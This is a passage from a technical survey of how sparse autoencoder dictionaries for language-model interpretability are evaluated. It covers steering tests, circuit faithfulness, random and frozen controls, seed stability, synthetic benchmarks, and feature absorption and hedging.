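The latents did worse with a second vector, meant to make the model talk about weddings. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents with clear and relevant meanings, these steered the model less effectively than the original vector for the same increase in loss. Some of the latents that mattered most were active on the prompt whose activations Conmy and Nanda had subtracted, and they could not explain why. A label that fits the text a latent fires on can therefore be a poor guide to what its direction does.

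A latent can also have a clear effect on the model's output even when the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts are much harder to describe than the words. Its detection score was only 0.6, so it would look like a poor latent if judged by that score alone.

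They therefore also described latents by their effects. A language model reads the tokens that become more likely when the latent is strengthened and writes a short description, such as "numbers". They then generate short continuations with and without the intervention, and measure how much more probable the steered text makes the description:

score = average of [ln p(description | steered text) − ln p(description | normal text)]

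If a second model gives the description a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the normal text, the log probabilities differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test than those with high fuzzing scores, which suggests that some of them had seemed uninterpretable only because researchers had described their inputs rather than their effects. In early layers, though, nearly all latents scored low on this test. A latent there affects the output only through many later layers, so a few generated words may not reveal what it does.

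### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can also set a latent to the value it takes on a different input. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, uses such swaps to test whether a method can change one attribute of something without changing the others. For example, researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris and record the latents' values at the city's name. They then run it on a prompt about Tokyo and replace the values of the latents thought to represent the country with those from Paris. The model should now place Tokyo in France but still give Japanese as the language spoken there.

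The benchmark's score is the average of how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Copying the entire activation from Paris would ideally change every attribute, scoring 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Leaving the activation unchanged would score 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so a score only slightly above that is weak evidence that a method has isolated the chosen attribute.

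The network produced each copied value on real text, so a swap avoids the extreme values common in steering. The combination may still be unnatural, since the network may never represent a city as being in France with every other attribute of Tokyo. A successful swap is evidence about the whole group of replaced latents. If changing the country took ten latents, the test does not show that any one of them means "country". Random controls are necessary here too, since in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for trained ones.

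### Assembling latents into circuits

Most behaviours depend on many latents in several layers. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour, usually drawn as a graph of units and their connections. Marks and colleagues built such graphs from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Li and Subramani adapted their method.

To find a circuit, researchers pair a prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. In the name task, which Cunningham and colleagues also used, the model has to name the person who receives an object, and the corrupted version swaps the two names. The researchers then estimate how much the correct answer's log-probability would change if each latent took its value from the corrupted prompt:

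effect ≈ (corrupted value − original value) × slope

The slope is the change in log-probability per unit of the latent's activity. If a latent falls from 4 to 1 and the slope is 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.6. One backward pass gives the slopes for all latents, whereas testing them directly would take a separate run for each. The estimate fails when the slope is near zero at the original value but large elsewhere, so Li and Subramani average the slope over five points between the two prompts. The latents with the largest effects form the circuit for that prompt.

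The graph also has a separate node for each dictionary's reconstruction error. Discarding the errors would change the model's predictions even before any ablation. On Li and Subramani's prompts for Gemma 2 2B, the error accounted for 6% of the variance in the first layer but 53% in one of the later layers. They held the errors at their original values while ablating latents, so the model with all its latents intact gave exactly its usual output. But removing a latent would normally change some of the later errors too, and holding them fixed leaves that part of the effect out of the measurement.

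Researchers evaluate a finished circuit by its faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m measures the behaviour, for example as the difference in log-probability between the right name and the wrong one. Its value is m_full for the intact model, m_circuit with only the circuit left, and m_none with everything ablated. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit is 75% faithful.

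Researchers measure completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. If m is still 2 afterwards, half of the behaviour survives, so the circuit is missing units that can do much of the same work. Ablating a complete circuit would leave almost none of the behaviour. A circuit can be fairly faithful but incomplete if the network has backup units outside it. Measured faithfulness and completeness both depend on whether the error nodes stay in place during the ablation, since they may carry part of the behaviour.

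Neither measure shows whether a circuit describes the task or only particular prompts, or whether it matters more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani tested both questions on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and multiple-choice questions. They used one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then defined the task's circuit as the latents that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

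The latent circuits were not very consistent. On average, 17% of the latents in a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. The share was 41% for addition, but 2% to 5% for Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. It was 91% to 100% when Li and Subramani built circuits from whole MLP layers and attention heads, which move information between tokens. They also tried dictionaries four times as wide on three tasks, but this did not make the latent circuits more consistent.

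In the name task, ablating all 256 shared latents left the model's accuracy at 100%. But ablating the latents in each prompt's own circuit lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

The latent circuits were more specific than those made of heads and layers. Ablating the circuit for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, and ablating the circuits for three multiple-choice tasks removed 55% to 72% of its accuracy on each. Ablating another task's circuit removed only 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. The name task and Boolean logic showed no such difference, but the model was close to guessing on Boolean logic before any ablation. Averaged over all six tasks, ablating a task's own circuit removed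 28 percentage points more of its original accuracy than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of heads and layers, the difference was about zero, because they share so many parts across tasks that ablating one damages the others. Neuron circuits were about as specific as latent circuits, but roughly ten times as large.

Li and Subramani call the results for latents preliminary because they cover one small model and its published dictionaries. When they repeated the analysis with a different way of estimating effects, the latent circuits were again specific but inconsistent. However, the two methods can select different units even when their totals are similar. Across five models, the circuits of heads and layers that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. Circuits that the main method found for two different tasks overlapped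 by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

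## Checking against random controls and repeated training

A good score supports a claim about a dictionary only if the score would be lower if the claim were false. To test this with random controls, researchers randomise part of the learned structure, keep the rest, and repeat the evaluation. If the score barely changes, a dictionary can score about as well without having learned the part they randomised.

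A random control can randomise the network's weights, which tests whether a score depends on anything the network learned. It can instead leave the network intact and randomise part of the dictionary, which tests whether the score depends on that part having been learned.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weight control covered one small transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and the corresponding output weights.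 The third used the model's published weights from before training.

Another control tested a case in which descriptions should fail. The trained model received a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common, and no description of the text could predict a latent's activity.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several depths, using 100 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with k = 32. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each dictionary and was then given the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that it ranked a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

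For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction measures were also broadly more similar between trained and random versions than between either and the noise control. Loss recovered was not a useful measure here, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without a dictionary.

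The descriptions of a random network's latents can be perfectly accurate. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The features in z are as sparse as before and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may still find them. If one of them marks the word "the", a latent that detects "the" will get a good description even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a random MLP can make its input easier to decompose sparsely. They do not determine which of the two effects explains their main result.

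One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the latent's total activity in its strongest examples that falls on token v. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy H of 0, and one that divides its activity evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.08. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was usually lower and did not increase with depth.

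High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since the noise control also had high entropy throughout, but its descriptions were useless. Only the later layers of the trained models had both widely spread activity and descriptions that predicted it, so researchers should report the two measures together.

Language data may also make it easier for SAEs to find interpretable features in random networks. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that many concepts in language are tied to rare words, so the text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are trained to find. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. They claim only that an average description score cannot establish that SAEs learn more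 from trained language models than from random ones, and leave open that they do.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary. They used three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
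- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three random starts for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) and Llama 3 8B (layer 16). One-latent probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a label, such as the topic of a news story. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

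| | Explained variance, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | One-latent probing, Gemma | RAVEL, Gemma | RAVEL, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Results for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma were similar, except that both strictly frozen controls reached an explained variance of about 0.6. In single runs of the BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160 and above, the fully trained dictionary scored about 0.73 on RAVEL and the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. On Gemma, latent descriptions averaged 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

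Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs, and that the usual evaluations therefore cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The first half of this conclusion depends heavily on the soft-frozen control, which is not random. A direction d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction d₀ can be written as

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to d₀. Training can choose u freely, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any such direction. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The constraint therefore leaves room for an alignment about 30 times as strong as chance.

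Korznikov and colleagues defend the control with a different calculation, which shows that the probability of a given feature direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting points is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but it only rules out a nearly exact match by a single latent, and several partial matches can add up. If five latents with unrelated starting points all move towards the same feature direction u and fire together with equal strength, their shared parts add up to a length of 5 × 0.6 = 3, while their random parts partly cancel and have a length of about 0.8 × √5 = 1.8. Their sum then has a cosine similarity of about 0.86 with u. Nobody has checked whether the soft-frozen dictionaries work this way, but this example shows that the constraint does not prevent it.

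Their own further tests also suggest that the permitted movement matters. With the limit tightened to 0.95, each direction can turn by only 18 degrees, but the dictionary still reached an explained variance of 0.69 on Gemma. A decoder frozen at the same kind of random start reached 0.43 and a fully trained one reached 0.85, so allowing this small movement closed about three fifths of the gap. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.56, the restricted one 0.68 and the fully trained one 0.72, so it closed about three quarters of the gap.

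The soft-frozen control does support a narrower conclusion, that an SAE can evidently score well without its directions moving far from their random start. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after only 5% of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, compared with 0.86 at the end. When someone interprets a decoder direction as the network's own direction for a concept, much of that direction may therefore be left over from initialisation.

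The strictly frozen controls are a better test of randomness, and they did worse on several measures. On Gemma, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.72 on RAVEL, where a trivial result is 0.5, and the frozen decoder scored only 0.55. On Llama, even the fully trained dictionary scored only 0.53, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one.

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained and frozen dictionaries 30 times on each measure, across two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The fully trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on RAVEL. Each dictionary had three runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

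The strictly frozen controls are not wholly random either, because each has one part that learns from real activations. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers also drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which gave better reconstructions than uniformly random directions.

These results are most damaging for description scores and one-latent probing, on which at least one control came within 0.03 of full training on Gemma. They are less damaging for explained variance and RAVEL, as long as researchers report the score of a strictly frozen dictionary next to their own. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data as any new type of SAE, with several random starts, and comparing the gaps separately for each measure.

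### Finding a latent by chance

Random dictionaries can do well on one-latent probing partly because researchers pick the best latent out of tens of thousands, and some latents will correlate with almost any label by chance. If a researcher tested each of a dictionary's 32,768 latents for a correlation with sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 1,640 would pass even if none were related to sentiment.

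Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of selected latents that have no real relation to the label. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent, generate a fake version, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the real ones do, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels.
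2. Fit one classifier that predicts the label from the real latents and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
3. Give each latent the score W, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Select all latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition below.

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

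The condition works because a latent unrelated to the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score clearly below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many score clearly above them by chance. The 0.1 in the condition limits the false discovery rate to 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this method to a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. It needs more examples than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity. The method selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. By the condition above, at most 11 latents can have scored lower than their knockoffs by that much. If the guarantee holds, about 13 or fewer of the 129 are expected to be false discoveries.

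The guarantee requires knockoffs that imitate the real latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a normal distribution, but latents are never negative and most are zero on most tokens. He doesn't establish how much this mismatch affects the 10% limit. Reducing the dictionary to its most active latents could also have removed rarely active ones that track sentiment closely.

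Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents he examined are noise or spurious correlations does not follow from his results. The method limits false discoveries, not missed ones, so some of the 383 rejected latents may be related to sentiment. A latent may also be rejected because other latents carry the same information, or because it represents something other than sentiment. Selecting a latent shows that it is statistically related to a label, but not that the network uses it.

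### How often the same latents return

Random controls remove learned structure. Researchers can also keep that structure and train the dictionary again, changing only the seed, which sets the run's random numbers. A latent that reflects the network, and not just one training run, should appear again in the new dictionary. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries for two different transformers, so they had to match latents by when they fire. With two dictionaries for the same network, researchers can compare the latents' directions directly.

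The simplest rule pairs each latent with the latent in the other dictionary whose decoder direction is most similar, and counts a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Several latents may then share one partner. One-to-one matching avoids this by finding the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. A stricter version runs one-to-one matching separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counts a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7.

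The percentage of shared latents can depend heavily on the matching rule, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits from three seeds. In one setup, 48% of latents had a partner with a decoder similarity above 0.7, but 1.7% met the strict rule.

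In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that 30% of latents were shared between runs. They saw the same kind of disagreement between runs for three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

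A single percentage cannot show whether all latents are somewhat unreliable or some are reliable and others are not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, which they define as having a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

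The average is much higher than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two figures are not comparable. Their dictionary was eight times as wide and was trained on a different model and site, and they also took the encoder directions into account.

Stable latents in these dictionaries fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero, with four times as many latents in the unstable groups because those latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents considerably worsened the reconstruction and the model's loss, while removing the unstable ones barely affected either. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

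They then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stability disappeared, but descriptions could still score highly, so measuring stability can reveal a difference between the trained and random models that description scores can miss. Both sets of dictionaries used the same training recipe, so the recipe alone cannot explain why so many latents recur for the trained model.

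### Different latents, same subspace

An unstable latent is not necessarily noise. Two runs can describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose that one run learns three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another run learns these three instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The second set is also made up of perpendicular directions of length 1, and it covers the same subspace. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the runs share no latents.

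Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They computed the main directions along which one dictionary's unstable latents spread, and these accounted for the unstable latents of other dictionaries almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise one dictionary's unstable latents from their directions worked about equally well on another dictionary. In an artificial example, features that shared a two-dimensional plane returned in about 25% of runs, while unrestricted features returned almost every time.

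In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents' subspace has an effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions spread) of about 450 to 500, out of 768 dimensions in the residual stream. That is 59% to 65%, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A subspace this large is much weaker evidence of a specific shared structure than a common plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

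### Changing the training

Instability depends partly on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, only 0.3% of the latents in a standard SAE with an L0 of 62 were unstable, but its explained variance was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the TopK SAE with k = 64. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 and a TopK SAE with k = 80 both had an explained variance of 0.90, but 4% of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 12% of the TopK SAE's.

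When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reported that latents need more data to stabilize than reconstruction does. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, loss recovered for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, but only 2% of latents were shared by the strict rule. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For standard SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

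Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner far more often, for 67% of the BatchTopK latents even at 5 million tokens. But such partners may have little in common. In one pair of latents from standard SAEs, with a moderate similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, the latent from the small run was described as being about medical topics and its partner as being about mathematical expressions and code.

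These figures measure how closely a small run resembles one large run, not how well two large runs agree. They may also overestimate agreement between independent runs. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. If the runs started from the same values, that may account for some of the agreement.

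Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a run on a random fraction of the data will recover the same directions as the full run as the amount of data grows. Two of these conditions are that training finds the best possible dictionary and that only one set of directions is best. The disagreement between seeds calls the second into question. If instability remains however much data is added, as the plateau in GPT-2 suggests, at least one of the conditions probably fails in practice.

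Researchers can also make a dictionary more stable by making it smaller. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among the latents that survived, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. At those percentages, the number of shared latents would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600, so the fraction rose mainly because so many other latents had disappeared. Steering with the surviving latents succeeded more often, in 13% of attempts compared with 6%, but this comparison excludes the 38% of sampled latents that had no valid description. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that simply training a smaller dictionary would achieve much of the same effect, but they did not test this.

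Researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new dictionary with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs, and it favours common latents over rare ones that might matter for a particular purpose.

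### Dictionaries of different widths

Even if every seed gave the same latents, they could still depend on the dictionary's width. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents are complete and whether they are indivisible.

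SAE stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by combining latents from dictionaries of different sizes. If a small dictionary were complete, latents from a larger one could add nothing to it. The researchers who used this method reported that their dictionaries were incomplete.

For the second question they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose data are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. It rewrites each direction as a sparse sum:

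dᵢ ≈ g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + g₃m₃ + …

where the m's are the meta-SAE's own directions and nearly all the g's are zero. A latent for Swedish novelists, for instance, might split into one direction for Sweden and one for novelists. Leask and colleagues found that latents often split into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. The wider dictionary had therefore not found indivisible units, even though its latents were more specific.

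A meta-SAE relies on the same sparsity assumption as any other SAE, so it can split a direction that the network itself does not split. The network might treat Swedish novelists as a single concept in some computations and as a combination of concepts in others. The match with the smaller SAE makes the result more convincing, but interventions are still needed to determine which description the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the width that suits the task.

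This advice agrees with Paulo and Belrose, who regard the latents as a practically useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the network uses. Instability is a serious problem for claims about which features the network uses. A researcher who finds 40 latents about deception in one dictionary cannot conclude that the model has 40 features for deception, because another seed or width could give a different number. The absence of a latent from one dictionary also does not show that the model lacks the concept.

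Disagreement between training runs matters less for claims about what a particular direction does. If steering along a direction changes the output as its description predicts, that result remains valid even if no other run finds the same direction. In the three-dimensional example, interventions along either set of directions could have predictable effects. But the researcher should describe the result as a fact about that direction, without calling the direction the network's own unit.

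Repeated training also helps find latents that a single run might miss. If a latent appears in 30% of runs, the chance that it appears in at least one of five independent runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

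## Testing on data whose true features are known

To check whether a dictionary has found the right features, researchers need cases where they already know the features. Repeated training runs can produce the same wrong answer, and random controls can only show that a score is too easy to reach. Researchers can generate artificial activations from features they have chosen, study a network that plays a board game, where anyone can compute the position, or use a language task whose circuit is already known.

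### Artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. Nobody can match the settings this well for a real network, because its number of features is unknown.

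Korznikov and colleagues first gave every feature the same probability of being present, 0.00625. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find other solutions.

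They then made the feature frequencies unequal, as in real text, ranging from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in 100. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, which would look respectable on a real network, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The test is unusually crowded, though. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. With 20 features present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the direction of an absent feature typically gives a false reading of about ±0.1 × √20, or ±0.45. For about 40 of the 3,180 absent features, the false reading exceeds 1, the average reading for a feature that is present. Even an encoder that used the true directions would often activate the wrong latents. But TopK found almost every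 direction under the same conditions when all features were equally frequent, so crowding alone does not explain why the other types failed in that case.

In another respect, the test is too easy because Korznikov and colleagues switched each feature on independently, so no two features occurred together more often than by chance. In language, many features are correlated or imply one another, which causes further errors.

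### Board games and a known circuit

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small transformers that predict the next move in chess and Othello games. The training transcripts list the moves but not the board positions. Yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position from its activations. The model therefore represents information that researchers can compute exactly from the moves.

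They listed 768 properties of a chess position, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 for Othello. They then tested how well latents detect these properties, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which a property holds, and recall is the share of cases with the property on which the latent fires. A dictionary's coverage is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. The second measure, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find the latents that detect a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, the property is predicted to hold whenever one of these latents fires, and the measure is the F1 score of the resulting board.

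| | Coverage, chess | Reconstruction, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike description scores for language models, these measures clearly separate trained networks from random ones. Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because many latents detect a particular arrangement of pieces. Such a latent fires correctly but misses other positions with the same knight on the same square, so finding them all takes several latents. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents also scored higher on these measures than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did not differ in L0 or loss recovered.

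Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they based the list of properties on their own knowledge of the games. A dictionary could score poorly because the network divides up the position differently from the list. Success on a board game may also not carry over to language, where nobody can write down such a list.

Language tasks with a known circuit are closer to the real problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries for the name task and used them as the standard for comparison. This method uses a real language model and real text, but the standard covers only one task and is only as accurate as the analysis of that task's circuit.

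### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces a general latent with several narrower ones, as happened with base64 in the one-layer model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one Gemma Scope dictionary had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". To detect splits, they train a probe to recognise the letter from the best latent, then from the best two, and so on, and they count a split when an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting does little harm as long as researchers find all the narrower latents.

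Absorption, as with the "mammal" latent that does not activate on pigs, is more harmful. It can happen when one feature always implies another. Since "lion" starts with L, suppose the network represents it as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1:

x = d_L + d_lion

If the dictionary has a latent for each direction, both have an activity of 1, and their sum, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ, is 2. Now suppose the "lion" latent learns the merged direction instead:

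d = (d_L + d_lion) / √2

This direction also has length 1, and an activity of √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs x perfectly. The sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, and L0 falls from 2 to 1. The general latent still works as before on every other word that starts with L. Training therefore favours the merged direction, and the general latent must be inactive on "lion", since the reconstruction would otherwise contain too much of d_L. Its encoder can do this with the weights d_L − d_lion, which give 1 on other L words but 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion".

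Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the merged direction is longer than 1, so the penalty on activity falls from 2 to 1. Even a small amount of merging lowers the loss, as long as the narrower feature sometimes occurs. They also report absorption in a toy example with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on activity but still benefits when one latent can replace two.

The general feature's latent sometimes stays weakly active when the narrower feature is also present. In a test where the general feature's strength varied, its latent had an activity of 0.22 when both features were present at strength 1, compared with 1 when the general feature occurred alone. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75 with the narrower one present, the latent did not fire. A monitor that ignores weak activity would miss the general feature in both cases.

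They then found absorption in a real model. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent appears to represent "starts with S", but it does not fire on the word "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

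When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating the latent for that word affected the answer far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the direction for "starts with S" from this latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using spelling information that the dictionary had merged into the word's latent.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for tokens on which a probe recognises the first letter but all the latents for that letter are inactive. They counted absorption only if one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. This rule probably misses many cases, but they still found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention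 has moved the spelling information to a different token.

### Hedging

A dictionary that is too narrow causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a feature has no latent of its own, a latent for a correlated feature can mix in part of it. In one example, a general feature, here called "animal", occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with a narrower feature, "dog", in 10%. Their directions are again perpendicular and of length 1. The SAE has one latent, which reads and writes along the same direction, and no constant term.

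If this direction is exactly "animal", the SAE reconstructs "animal" alone perfectly but misses the whole "dog" part when both occur, so the average squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The direction with the lowest error is instead

d = 0.96 d_animal + 0.29 d_dog

The error on "animal" alone rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error on the two together falls from 1 to 0.45. The average error is now 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the latent fires on the same activations either way. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the missing one.

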